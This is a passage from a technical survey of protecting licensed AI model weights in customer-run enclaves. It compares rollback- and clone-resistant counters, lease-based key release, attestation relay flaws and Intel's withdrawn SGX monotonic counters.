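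Niu and colleagues also change enrolment by replacing ROTE's administrator with a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties maintain jointly. Each machine writes an entry there once, under an identifier derived from its sealing key. If the owner later tries to enrol the same machine in a new group, the program finds the old entry and stops. They specified this step but did not implement it, so their measurements cover only what happens after enrolment.

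*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a ledger whose trusted code is meant to be short enough for a customer to audit. Applications can only append entries to the ledger, which is kept in ordinary, untrusted cloud storage. Small programs inside enclaves, called endorsers, hold only the ledger's tail. To get the latest entry, an application sends a random number, and a quorum of endorsers signs the tail together with that number, so the host can't replay an old answer. The endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier tail.

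Nimble also protects against an operator who collects two different files with the same label. The application first writes its new record to storage, labelled 951, and then appends a hash of that record to the ledger. If the power fails in between, storage is one record ahead of the ledger, and the restarted application completes the missing append. If the operator has kept a second file labelled 951, its hash won't match the one in the ledger. This part of the design is worth copying even on a single machine if the developer needs to store more than a plain count.

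Angel and colleagues proved the safety of the core protocol with a program verifier. They rely on the provider for availability, since it could refuse to run the service anyway, and they exclude physical attacks. Nimble also lets the provider replace the endorsers over time, which matters for a service that runs longer than its machines last, though a 30-day licence could do without it.

Another approach uses no helper machines and has users' clients store the record instead. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (LCM), Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) have each client keep a sequence number from its last request and a hash that summarises the history up to that point. The client sends both with its next request. If they don't match the enclave's own record of that client, the host has rolled something back and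 the enclave halts. LCM detects an attack but can't undo it. A host that splits the users between two copies of the enclave has to keep them apart from then on, because a user who moves from one copy to the other exposes the fork.

LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust each other. When a company rents a cloud server, a rollback harms the clients, so they have every reason to report it. In the hospital, the clients are the doctors' computers, which belong to the party that gains from the rollback. The operator could restore the day-1 file on the server and the matching day-1 values on every desktop, and no check would fail. LCM could work for a licence only if the developer were one of the clients.

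An enclave runs its program faithfully, but it may come back from a restart with old data. Designers of replicated systems have traditionally assumed either that a failed machine stops or that it may do anything at all. Software built only for crashes isn't designed to handle old data, and software built for arbitrary behaviour needs more machines than the problem requires. In 2023 researchers proposed a "restart-rollback" model, in which the code always runs correctly and only the saved data can be stale. *TEE Is Not a Healer*, by Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, begins from the same observation, that an enclave's protection lapses once the power is off, and studies how to build reliable storage from such machines. The restart-rollback model fits the threat to the hospital's licence as long as the chips' security isn't broken.

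ROLLBACCINE, by Chu and colleagues, copies a whole disk to a second machine without any change to the application. It ran 208 times as fast as the best earlier system with the same rollback resistance, which did require changes to the application. The only benchmark with high overhead was a mail-server workload that keeps forcing small writes to disk. Updating a licence record also forces a small write, but only once per batch, and the record is far too small to need a copy of the whole disk.

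HarborMaster, a system by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues for clusters of enclaves that process data together, copies less, but it only detects rollback and does not prevent it. If a worker restarts from a point before it produced a result that another worker has already used, the logs contain an effect without a cause. Checking for this avoids the constant coordination and large logs of earlier detectors. No other worker uses the results of a licence enclave that works alone, so HarborMaster's method would help only if the model ran as part of a larger cluster.

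| System | Conditions of the test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | Group on a local network | 1 to 2 ms per update |
| ROTE | Group spread over distant sites | Hundreds of milliseconds or more per update |
| LCM | Key-value store in an SGX enclave | 72 to 98 percent of the store's throughput without LCM |
| Narrator | 5 nodes, simulated local network | About 6,000 updates a second at 3 to 8 ms |
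| Narrator | Simulated 20 ms round trip between nodes | About 45 to 50 ms per update |
| Nimble | Ledger in an in-memory store | About 50,000 requests a second in under 3 ms |
| Nimble | Ledger in Microsoft's Azure cloud tables | About 3,000 writes a second at 30 ms |
| ROLLBACCINE | Databases and file systems | At most 19 percent overhead, except on one benchmark |

In Niu and colleagues' comparison, ROTE handled 231 updates a second and a TPM counter 81. The hospital needs one update per batch, or one every 43 minutes, so even a TPM would be fast enough. Brandenburger and colleagues remark that a delay of several milliseconds is acceptable for digital rights management, and a model licence is more or less a form of that. Speed matters only when one group serves many customers. At 6,000 updates a second, a single Narrator group could record every query from about 150,000 such hospitals.

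### Copies that run side by side

A group of enclaves can keep cloned copies from exceeding the query limit only if the enclave running the model checks with the group for every batch. If two copies read the count only once, at the end of day 1, each can serve the remaining 97,000 queries, for a total of 194,000.

Licence records that hold more than a count are harder to protect. Briongos and colleagues attacked a version of BI-SGX, a system for computing on private data, in which each stored item is labelled with the value of a monotonic counter. They started two copies and froze the first just after it had raised the counter. Once the second had raised it too, they let both continue. Each copy then read the same counter value and sealed different data under the same label. A hospital that divided its quota among wards could end up with two valid ledgers for the same batch, and the operator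 could choose between them.

The remedy is an update that succeeds only if the record has not changed since the enclave last read it. Nimble's append command works this way by including the position where the application expects to write. If two copies try to write entry 951, one fails. Each copy should also write its own random number into the licence record. Otherwise two copies that reserve the same batch might produce identical entries, and the host could show one receipt to both.

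Some licences have to limit the number of running copies directly. If the developer sells 30 days of running time, two copies running at once do two hours' work in every hour of clock time. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called LLD that allows only one instance at a time. The paper first considers a server that checks whether an older instance is still alive before it admits a new one. The host can delay the older instance's reply, so the server must either admit a possible clone or lock the customer out after every real crash. LLD instead uses a lease of a few seconds.

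Each instance picks a random identifier when it starts and requests the lease from a lease server, which stores the holder's identifier and the expiry time. The holder can renew the lease, but no other instance can get it until it expires. Code inside the enclave checks the lease every second and before any system call that could let results out, so an instance that has lost its lease shuts down before it can respond to a request.

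The server has to wait a little longer than the lease itself. If every clock is within *ε* of the true time, two clocks can differ by 2*ε*, and the old instance may take one more checking period *P* to notice that its time is up. So the server admits a newcomer only at

expiry + 2*ε* + *P*

With clocks accurate to within a tenth of a second and a check every second, a crashed model could restart 1.2 seconds after its lease ended.

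The lease server could itself be cloned or rolled back, so Fernandez and colleagues store the leases in a replicated database on three fixed machines, each with its own hardware counter. To run the database on one of these machines, an instance must write its identifier into the counter and then wait long enough for any earlier instance to detect that it has been replaced. The researchers checked this procedure with a model checker, which searches a protocol's possible states for violations. Under a standard transaction benchmark, a fully protected MariaDB database lost less than 12 percent of its speed, while the small database that stores the leases lost 43 to 49 percent.

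LLD thus still needs hardware counters, but on three other servers instead of the customer's. It also assumes that every machine has a trustworthy clock, and the paper does not cover the clock's design. Both requirements are harder to meet at the hospital than in a data centre.

Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, a defence that needs neither counters nor helpers. It fills a chosen part of the processor's cache with its own data and measures how quickly it can read the data back. A second copy of the same program uses the same part of the cache and pushes the first copy's data out, so the reads slow down. With a busy application in the background, detection still reached an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This is enough to catch an operator who runs copies at the same time, but one who runs them in turn, freezing one while the other works, might escape detection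 because the copies would not compete for the cache.

Proof of Luck, one of the 72 applications examined, has a cruder defence against running two copies. It claims every hardware counter on the machine at startup, so none are left for a second copy. On a shared server this deprives other applications of counters, but it would do little harm on a machine dedicated to one model. The defence only works if the machine has such counters.

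### Who runs the other machines

The hard case is a recipient who owns the whole group, and the designs differ in how they cope with it. Suppose the hospital buys three extra servers and puts them in the same room. ROTE's guarantee doesn't cover the operator resetting all the machines together, but he can now do that. The count returns to zero, which matches the licence record from the day of delivery, so he has 100,000 queries again. This takes only one person with access to one room, though it might seem far-fetched to a bank with servers in several cities.

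Narrator and Nimble assume that a cloud provider owns every machine and may be hostile, which is much closer to the hospital's position. In Narrator, a restarted machine may rejoin only after it has received messages from *f* + 1 working ones. If the operator restarts all of them, none can ever rejoin, so the licence becomes permanently unusable instead of being reset. Under the same rule, an ordinary power cut in the server room would permanently destroy a paid licence. The hospital could put the machines in separate buildings with separate power supplies, but it would probably still want a written promise of a replacement licence.

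The owner could also set up a second group from scratch. Narrator uses a blockchain to prevent this, but a developer can do it more simply. At delivery, the key broker attests the machines, writes their public keys into the licence, and refuses to release the model key to any other group. The hospital can then run without outside contact for the rest of the term. This looks like the best version of a group under one owner. Its remaining weakness is that the hospital has physical possession of every machine that protects the count, and Angel and colleagues warn that current enclaves do not protect against someone with physical access.

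Several recipients could guard each other's counts instead. Five hospitals might each run one node, with a quorum of three, so that any two could be offline. No single operator could reset the group, but all five would gain from running more queries than they paid for. If they all agreed to reset their machines at the same time, each would get a fresh quota under ROTE's rule but lose its licence under Narrator's. Hospitals competing for the same patients might also learn how busy each other's models are, because updates arrive once per batch even when they are encrypted.

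A third party with no stake in the quota, such as a cloud company, could keep the count as a service. The developer and the hospital would have to trust it to keep the service running, but not to count honestly. Signal, the messaging company, already runs something similar for its users' backups. Angel and colleagues describe how its service limits wrong PIN guesses with a count stored inside cloud enclaves, and Niu and colleagues note that Signal replicates that data with a standard consensus protocol. A limit on PIN guesses is the same kind of quota as a limit on queries under a licence. One flaw in a manufacturer's design can expose every chip of that type, so the operator would do well to use enclaves from more than one manufacturer. Nimble already runs on both Intel and AMD enclaves.

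The developer could also run the other nodes itself. In a group of three with a quorum of two, control depends on who runs two of the nodes. If the hospital does, it can keep working when the developer's node is unreachable, but the developer can't revoke the licence. If the developer does, the hospital needs its approval to start each batch of 100 queries. The developer can then revoke permission by not answering, and the model stops when the current batch runs out, after about 43 minutes of normal use. But the hospital then loses the independence that made a local record attractive, and a single server run by the developer could do much the same job.

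## Renewing permission from the developer's server

If the developer keeps the licence record in a database on its own server, the hospital's disk holds only the encrypted weights, which never change. The enclave keeps the model key in memory, so it loses the key at every restart and has to ask the developer for it again. The operator gains nothing by restoring the disk to its day-1 state, because the query count is in the developer's database, which he can't reach.

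The developer revokes permission by refusing to renew it, and an operator who disconnects the network to block the refusal also gets no renewal.

The server can also use leases to enforce the other limits. For an end date, it shortens the last lease to expire on that date, so the enclave doesn't need to track the date. For a quota, it attaches an allowance of queries to each lease and subtracts the allowance from the total when it grants the lease. Ten copies of the enclave would need ten allowances, all drawn from the same 100,000 queries. If the enclave crashes, the hospital loses whatever remains of the current allowance. At an orderly shutdown, the enclave can set its allowance to zero and report the unused part. The report is reliable because the server has checked the program that sends it.

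In return the hospital gives up the independence and privacy of a local record. The developer has to look after the database, because restoring a backup from before a revocation would make a withdrawn licence valid again. The developer would be the one harmed by that mistake, but it is also able to prevent it.

### One lease from request to lapse

The enclave program contains the public key of the developer's licence server. That key is part of the program's measurement, so the operator can't swap in his own and grant himself leases. A 24-hour lease then works like this:

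1. The enclave generates a temporary key pair in its own memory and contacts the server over the hospital's network.
2. The server sends a challenge, a random number *N*ₛ that it will accept only once.
3. The enclave picks a random number of its own, *N*ₑ. It requests an attestation that includes Hash(temporary public key ‖ *N*ₛ ‖ *N*ₑ), using a field in the signed report that the chip leaves for the program to fill.
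4. The enclave starts a stopwatch and sends the attestation, the temporary public key and *N*ₑ.
5. The server checks the signature, the measurement and the challenge, and looks up the licence. If all is well, it records the grant and sends a signed reply with *N*ₑ, the length of the lease and the allowance. It adds the model key, encrypted under the temporary public key.
6. The enclave checks the server's signature and *N*ₑ, decrypts the weights and starts answering queries.
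7. Some hours before the lease ends, the enclave repeats steps 2 to 5 with new random numbers. The reply to a renewal doesn't have to contain the model key, which the enclave still has.
8. If the stopwatch reaches 24 hours and no new grant has come, the enclave stops serving and wipes the key and the weights.

*N*ₑ prevents the operator from replaying an old grant to the enclave, and *N*ₛ prevents the operator from sending the server an attestation recorded weeks earlier.

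### How long the model can run after revocation

Let *t*₀ be the moment when the enclave starts its stopwatch, *t*₁ the moment when the server grants the lease, and *L* the length of the lease. The server can't answer a random number that the enclave hasn't sent yet, so *t*₀ ≤ *t*₁. The enclave stops at *t*₀ + *L* unless it gets a new grant. If the developer revokes the licence at time *R*, the server grants nothing after that, so the last grant has *t*₁ ≤ *R*. Therefore:

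end of use = *t*₀ + *L* ≤ *t*₁ + *L* ≤ *R* + *L*

A model stops running within one lease term of being revoked. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in the hospital's model at noon on day 12 and revokes it immediately, the model stops by noon on day 13, even if the operator blocks every message. It will usually stop sooner, because an enclave that renews its 24-hour lease every 12 hours will, on average, have last renewed six hours before the revocation, leaving 18 hours on the lease.

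Delaying the reply doesn't help the operator. If he holds it back for three hours, the enclave can use it for only 21 hours, and after 24 hours it is useless. Delaying the request has the same effect, because the stopwatch is already running.

This only works if the stopwatch starts when the request goes out. If the enclave started it when the reply came in, the operator could let the enclave request a renewal on the morning of day 12, hold the reply, and deliver it on day 300. The model would then run for another 24 hours, long after the revocation. With several copies waiting for replies, the operator could hold several replies and run the model for several more days.

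The same inequality applies when a developer allows only one running copy. Like LLD's lease server, the developer's server must wait until the old lease is sure to have expired before it admits a restarted enclave. It has *t*₁ but not *t*₀, so it waits a full term from the last grant, and a crash may leave the hospital without its model for most of a day. With a quota, the server can admit the restarted enclave immediately, because extra copies only use up the same 100,000 queries faster.

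The time between two readings of the stopwatch adds to the limit, as LLD's checking period does, so an enclave that sends the model's answer piece by piece should read the stopwatch before each piece. The server and the enclave don't have to agree on the time of day, but the bound no longer holds if the host can slow the enclave's stopwatch.

### Checking at startup or at every query

The idea of withholding the key dates back to at least 2020, when *Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues) used it to protect a speech-recognition model on a phone-class Arm processor. The vendor derives a key from the enclave's public key and a random number, encrypts the model with it, and sends the encrypted copy to the device, which keeps it in ordinary storage. When the enclave starts, the vendor sends the key unless the licence has expired. The random number ties each key to one version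 of the model, so the user can't return to an older copy after an update.

Once the enclave has the key, it answers any number of queries without contacting the vendor. Between queries the system gives the processor core back to the phone but keeps the enclave's memory locked. That saves time and lets the phone work offline, but the licence check happens only at startup, so a user who never shut the enclave down could keep using the model after the licence expired. The enclave slowed the test model only slightly. The model, a 49-kilobyte network that recognised ten spoken words, processed 100 seconds of audio in 387 milliseconds inside the enclave and 379 outside it, with 75 percent accuracy in both cases.

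AIGovTool is a 2023 demonstration by the start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns a model and a "borrower" who runs it on their own premises without access to the weights. The custodian sets a limit on the number of requests and starts a server, and the borrower starts an SGX enclave that contains no model. The enclave proves its identity to the custodian's server, receives the model over an encrypted connection, and begins answering requests. When it reaches the limit, the enclave requests more, and the custodian approves or refuses. The custodian can also shut the server down, after which every query fails. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical model.

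Mithril describes the budget check in two ways. In the demonstration, the enclave checks with the custodian's server before each query. In the step-by-step workflow, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the server only to ask for an increase. The off-switch takes effect immediately only under the per-query check. If the enclave kept the budget itself, a borrower with 5,000 requests left could still use all of them after the custodian revoked access.

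Checking every query amounts to a lease that lasts for one query. It has the same weakness as OML's permission strings, because any interruption in the connection between the two buildings would stop the next answer. Refusing one borrower's licence is a less damaging way to revoke access than shutting down the server, which cuts off every borrower who depends on it.

AIGovTool's custodian sends the whole model at startup. That was fine for COVIDNet, but sending a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit line would keep the hospital waiting more than two hours after each restart. If the encrypted weights are already on the hospital's disk, the server only has to send a key of a few dozen bytes. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes the system as "not necessarily deployable as is". It ran on CPUs, which are slow for AI,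 and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The institute nevertheless imagined the United States leasing its advanced models to allied countries in this way.

### Who may ask the broker for the key

A key broker has to identify the program requesting a key, and the attestation often isn't enough to do that. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. The chip measures a confidential virtual machine when it boots, so programs that start later don't appear in the measurement, and two different programs on the same virtual machine present the same attestation. If the broker relied on the attestation alone, the hospital could run its own small program beside the approved one, request the model key, and write the weights to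 disk.

Confidential AI therefore gives each program its own identity and ties it to the attestation. The broker's policy covers the program's start-up settings as well as its code, so a pod (Kubernetes' unit for running a program) with the right code but different settings gets no key. For a lease, the settings matter as much as the code, since an option might point the program at a different licence server. The company also treats Kubernetes' management software as hostile, because whoever runs it, which at the hospital is the operator, could give a program a false identity.

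Confidential AI puts the broker inside a confidential virtual machine. A developer could then host the broker with a cloud company without revealing the keys to that company. But the broker now holds the licence record, so its host could restore an old copy of that record. A cloud company has little reason to do this, but running the broker on the hospital's own machines would bring back the rollback problem.

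The developer should also store the key that signs leases apart from the model key. Someone who stole only the signing key could keep extending the lease of an enclave that was already running. They couldn't start a new one without the model key, so their access would end when the machine next lost power.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) turns these ideas into a format that other companies can adopt. OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a pre-1.0 specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that most confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas "WCM protects the model from the customer."

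The manifest is a file that identifies a specific set of weights and states the conditions for opening them. It lists the measurements of the approved serving programs and the hardware evidence that each must present. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The hospital's developer could fill both roles or appoint someone else as custodian. The manifest can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a scheme for proving who published a model file, to connect it to the weights' origin.

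Anyone can write a lenient policy and sign it with their own keys. The Agentic AI Foundation article on the format explains that valid signatures on a policy supplied by the caller don't give it any authority. The broker must therefore be set up in advance to accept a particular manifest. In the public example, it stores the manifest's identity before any request arrives.

Key release follows steps 2 to 5 of the lease above. The broker also checks revocation status, and if the policy requires it, the GPU must supply evidence too, not just the CPU.

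After release, WCM requires the serving program to renew its authorization at a configured interval. If the authorization lapses, the program must stop serving and wipe the key it holds. The Agentic AI Foundation article leaves the team that deploys the model to connect this lease rule to the code that answers queries and to find a suitable time source. The limit of one lease term depends on both, so a developer should examine the finished serving program before adding its measurement to the manifest.

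Siddique also ran the public example with version 0.28.2 of the toolkit. The broker released a key to a program whose measurement was on the list and refused a program whose measurement wasn't. All 91 checks in the test suite passed. Pogorelec reports 32 checks at the first of four levels, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Siddique says the tests cover signatures on the manifest, release of the key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. If the four levels match these areas in that order, only 12 of the 91 checks concern what happens after the enclave has the key, which is the part that matters for expiry.

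These results show that the reference code makes the right decisions on the inputs it receives, but they don't show how the hardware behaves. The example uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary Python process. It loads no weights and starts no enclave. The tests on CPU evidence rely on synthetic root certificates, and the suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Siddique describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification.

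OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of the toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files, which makes it easier for outsiders to confirm that a measurement belongs to the published source. This is better evidence than the public example, but it comes from the company that sells the product and covers only the release of the key. Pogorelec mentions no trial on real hardware in which the authorization lapsed and the model stopped.

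### What the enclave has to erase

An enclave that has already decrypted the weights can keep answering queries after it wipes the model key, so it has to refuse queries to end use. The wipe keeps the model from starting again and leaves less in memory for a later attacker to find. It should cover the decrypted weights as well as the key, in both CPU and GPU memory.

It is hard to show that a program has erased a key from memory. The toolkit can mark a key as wiped, but Siddique writes that this change of state in Python doesn't show that the memory itself has been cleared. Python may make several copies of a value as it runs, and the program can't reach all of them. It is more dependable to shut down the enclave and leave the erasure to the hardware. The system that Bayerl and colleagues built on does this on Arm chips, clearing an enclave's memory before returning it to the phone. On servers,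 the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory under a temporary key, and any data left there becomes unreadable once that key is gone.

The host can still prevent the wipe by freezing the enclave just before the lease ends. A frozen enclave can't answer queries, and if the operator wakes it after the lease ends, it checks the elapsed time and stops. A hostile operator therefore can't keep using the model past the lease, but can keep the weights in encrypted memory for as long as the enclave stays frozen. This matters only if the operator can attack the chip itself.

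### Relayed attestation

The lease protocol assumes that the attestation comes from the enclave that will receive the key, but an attestation proves only that some genuine enclave produced it. In a relay attack, the operator writes a program that poses as the enclave, forwards the server's challenge to a real enclave, and passes back the answer. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which presents a protocol for attesting the client end of a connection, describes a version of this attack in which the request goes to a second machine running the expected software. If the server then sent the model key to the operator's program, the operator could decrypt the weights and use them without any expiry rule.

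Step 5 blocks the simple form of the attack. The server encrypts the model key under the temporary public key in the attestation, and only the real enclave has the matching private key. The operator's program can't read the message and can only pass it on, as the host already could. WCM uses the same defence.

Research on attested TLS in 2026 has cast doubt on that defence. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, opens with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. Attested TLS adds an enclave's attestation to the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, using ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. None prevented relays. The attack is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to SC Media's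 *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

The result relies on the strong assumption that the attacker knows the enclave's temporary private key. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina make this point in *TLS and TEEs* about their own affected product, Cocos AI. Cocos AI puts a hash of the temporary public key and a random number into the attestation, much as step 3 does, and they maintain that it is secure if the private key never leaves the enclave. They also accept the criticism that its security then rests entirely on that assumption.

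Assuming that the enclave's temporary private key stays secret adds less risk for a lease than for attested TLS in general. An attacker who can read that key from the enclave's memory can presumably read the model key and the weights there too, so a stronger link between the attestation and the connection wouldn't protect the developer.

An attacker who can guess the private key without breaking into the enclave is more worrying. Sardar and colleagues include this case in their threat model and point to a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success. An operator who could predict the enclave's temporary key could decrypt the model key as it is sent to the enclave. Tying the attestation to the TLS session might not help, since the enclave may draw its part of the session secret from the same bad source. Mixing random numbers from several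 sources is a better remedy.

They also list random-number generators that a host has cloned or rolled back, which would make the cloning attack on leases possible again. Two copies of the enclave that started from the same generator state would pick the same temporary key and the same *N*ₑ. The server would see one request, and both copies would accept its reply. Each could then use the full allowance, so the server would count only half of the actual use.

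Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is set up instead of during the handshake. In slides for a standards meeting in March, Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on that arrangement, though this is weaker than a proof. The arrangement suits leases because the enclave has to attest again at every renewal anyway, so adding attestation to the handshake would only add complexity. Miladinovic and colleagues object that some application data would flow before the attestation is complete. For a lease, that is harmless as long as the server sends nothing secret until it has finished checking. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) applies the same rule with the roles reversed, so the client holds back its data until it has verified the server's enclave and drops the data if the check fails.

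Vendors have started to change their products. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI now ties the attestation to keys from the TLS session. Privasys stopped using attestation in the handshake in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues count Meta and Edgeless Systems among those still vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the flaw, so a developer who builds a licence server on attested TLS shouldn't rely on an ordinary audit alone.

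Sealing the key to the enclave also doesn't show where that enclave is. The hospital's operator could forward the server's challenge to an approved enclave at another hospital, which would receive the key and run the model under the first hospital's licence. The weights would stay protected and the lease would still expire, but the wrong customer would be using the model. AMD's attestation reports include a chip identifier, so the developer can prevent this by writing the chip's identifier into the licence.

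*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a broader remedy, in which an organisation vouches to anyone relying on an attestation that its machines are kept where nobody can tamper with them. This would help a hospital that sends patient data to a cloud, but not a developer who ships weights to the hospital, because the hospital would be vouching for its own machines and would have a reason to tamper with them.

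## Do current processors give enclaves a counter they can trust?

The hospital's own server can enforce the licence only if it contains a counter that the operator can't reset. Intel built such a counter for SGX enclaves but later withdrew it. The confidential virtual machines that most cloud providers now favour have no counter of their own, so a developer has to use one in a separate security chip, in protected flash memory, or on another machine.

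### Intel's counters for SGX

*Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017), an Intel white paper, describes a service that gave enclaves monotonic counters and a coarse timer. Its main example is digital rights management, where a media licence may set an expiry date and limit the number of plays. Intel's developer kit included a sample program that enforced both limits. The hospital's licence differs from such a media licence only in the size of the file it protects.

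SGX itself doesn't provide a counter. Intel implemented counters using the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small computer inside the chipset with its own firmware, a battery-backed clock and some replay-protected storage. That storage was small, so Intel wrote a Platform Services Enclave to sit between the engine and developers' enclaves. This enclave kept all the counters in a database and stored only a hash of the database in the engine.

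A developer's enclave could create a counter, raise it, read it or delete it. Raising one went like this:

1. The developer's enclave opens an encrypted session with the Platform Services Enclave. Each checks a report from the processor to confirm that the other runs on the same chip.
2. The developer's enclave sends the counter's unique identifier.
3. The Platform Services Enclave checks that this program may use the counter. The creator can restrict access by program measurement, by the developer's signing key, or by both.
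4. It recalculates the hash of the database and compares it with the hash in the engine. If the host has restored an old database, the two differ.
5. It raises the counter, saves the database and sends the new hash to the engine.

The hashes form a tree, so each check covers only one branch of the database. The value at the top is

root = Hash(left ‖ right ‖ pairing nonce ‖ epoch)

The pairing nonce is a random number that identifies one pairing of the Platform Services Enclave with one engine. The epoch is another random number, which the engine replaces whenever it can no longer guarantee that its storage is trustworthy. If either number changes, earlier databases no longer match, and the Platform Services Enclave discards every counter.

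Intel controlled both ends of the link. The Platform Services Enclave had to attest to an Intel server to get its certificate, the engine received its key at the factory, and the two verified each other before they exchanged anything. The host carried the messages and could block them, but it couldn't forge them. The developer's key broker could also check both components, because the developer's enclave could forward their security details with its own attestation.

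### How long a counter lasts

The counters were slow. Matetic and colleagues needed 80 to 250 milliseconds to increment one, depending on the machine, and 60 to 140 milliseconds to read it. Brandenburger and colleagues measured an average of 60 milliseconds per increment on Windows, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports a maximum of 20 increments a second. That is too slow for a busy database. But a language model takes seconds to write an answer, so users would not notice an extra quarter of a second at the start of every hundredth query.

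Writing to Intel's counters wears out the memory behind them, which became unusable after 1.05 million writes in Matetic and colleagues' tests. A counter incremented every 250 milliseconds would reach that total in about three days. In their paper on *CRISP*, a system that protects stored files against rollback, Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024) give a range of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes for the counters in TPMs. The table applies Intel's limit and the lower TPM limit to different ways of enforcing a licence.

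| When the enclave raises the counter | Intel's SGX counter (1.05 million writes) | Weakest TPM (300,000 writes) |
|---|---|---|
| Every query, at one query a second | 12 days | 3.5 days |
| Every query, at the hospital's rate | 315 days | 90 days |
| Every minute | 2 years | 208 days |
| Every 100 queries, at the hospital's rate | 86 years | 25 years |
| Every hour | 120 years | 34 years |
| Every day | About 2,900 years | About 820 years |

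Counter wear rules out counting every query on a busy server, but it hardly matters for a licence that counts queries in batches or renews once a day. These counters would have been good enough for a model licence, although most research on rollback treats them as useless because it focuses on databases.

Other programs on the machine probably share the same limit of a million writes, because every counter change writes a new hash to the same storage. An operator could therefore wear out the memory deliberately by running a program that increments its own counter continuously for one to three days. If the model's enclave fails closed, the operator would gain nothing and lose the rest of the licence.

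PALÆMON, the key-management service in *Trust Management as a Service*, limits wear on its counter by incrementing it only at startup. The counter then stays ahead of the stored data until the service makes the two match, which it must do before it can start again. A crash before then would leave them mismatched, so this method suits the hospital less well than batching, which already makes wear negligible.

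### What happens when a counter disappears

Matetic and colleagues found that it was easy to delete every SGX counter on a machine, either by reinstalling Intel's platform software or by removing the battery that preserves the BIOS settings. After a reinstallation, the counters wouldn't work again until the software contacted an Intel server, which an isolated machine couldn't do.

Deleting the counter does not necessarily give the operator a new quota. A new counter gets a new identifier, so the hospital's sealed record would still refer to the deleted counter, and the enclave would stop. But if the program treats a missing record as a first start, the operator could delete both the counter and the record, and the program would create a new counter at zero. A developer can prevent this by sealing the model key in the same file as the counter's identifier. Deleting the file then deletes the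 key, and every older copy of the file refers to the deleted counter, so the enclave would still stop.

CRISP, a general-purpose system by Hartono and colleagues, recovers from lost files in a way that can be unsafe for a licence. When it finds a counter ahead of its stored files, it halts until the user either restores the right files or removes them. If the user removes them, CRISP creates a new counter and starts afresh. This suits someone who has lost a database, but a licensee could defeat the licence by deleting everything and starting again, unless that meant going back to the developer for the key.

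Intel documents another set of counters in the same engine, for applets, which are small signed programs that run inside it. According to Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, on PCs that keep the value in ordinary flash memory with a coin battery, clearing the BIOS settings returns the counter to zero. If a licence used such a counter, the operator could clear the settings and restore the sealed file from the day of delivery. The counter and the count in the file would then match at zero, and he would have 100,000 queries again. The simple design in which the enclave ignores the file and stops at 1,000 batches would fail in the same way. Platform Services avoided this because a reset changed the epoch as well as the value.

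Intel also allows each applet only 100 increments or resets per day or per reboot, to limit wear on the flash. The hospital's 33 batches a day would stay within that limit. On PCs without a coin battery, the same kind of flash has no replay protection.

The safe rule is for the enclave to stop whenever its counter is missing or new. Under that rule, the hospital can no longer use the model if the counter's battery dies of old age.

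### Why Intel withdrew the service

Intel added Platform Services to its Linux software in version 1.8, but the service also needed a separate client program. An Intel employee told a user of the company's support forum that Intel was not distributing that program for Linux "due to multiple factors".

Sources disagree about which version completed the removal. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021, dates the removal from all Linux machines, including PCs, to version 2.9 of the developer kit, while forum posts give 2.8. According to the release notes (Intel, 2026), the removal took two steps and was complete by version 2.8. Intel first removed the Platform Services enclaves in version 2.7.100 of the platform software, the part that runs on the customer's machine, after which every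 call to the service returned an error. In version 2.8 of the developer kit, it removed the files that programs needed to make those calls.

Server processors never offered the counters. Intel states in another support article that enclaves on server hardware have no Platform Services Enclave, and the April 2026 release notes for the platform software still exclude Xeon servers. The hospital's machine has to be a server to run a large model, so it could not have used Intel's counters even when Intel supported them. When Strackx and Piessens presented Ariadne as ready for SGX, they relied on a service for PCs.

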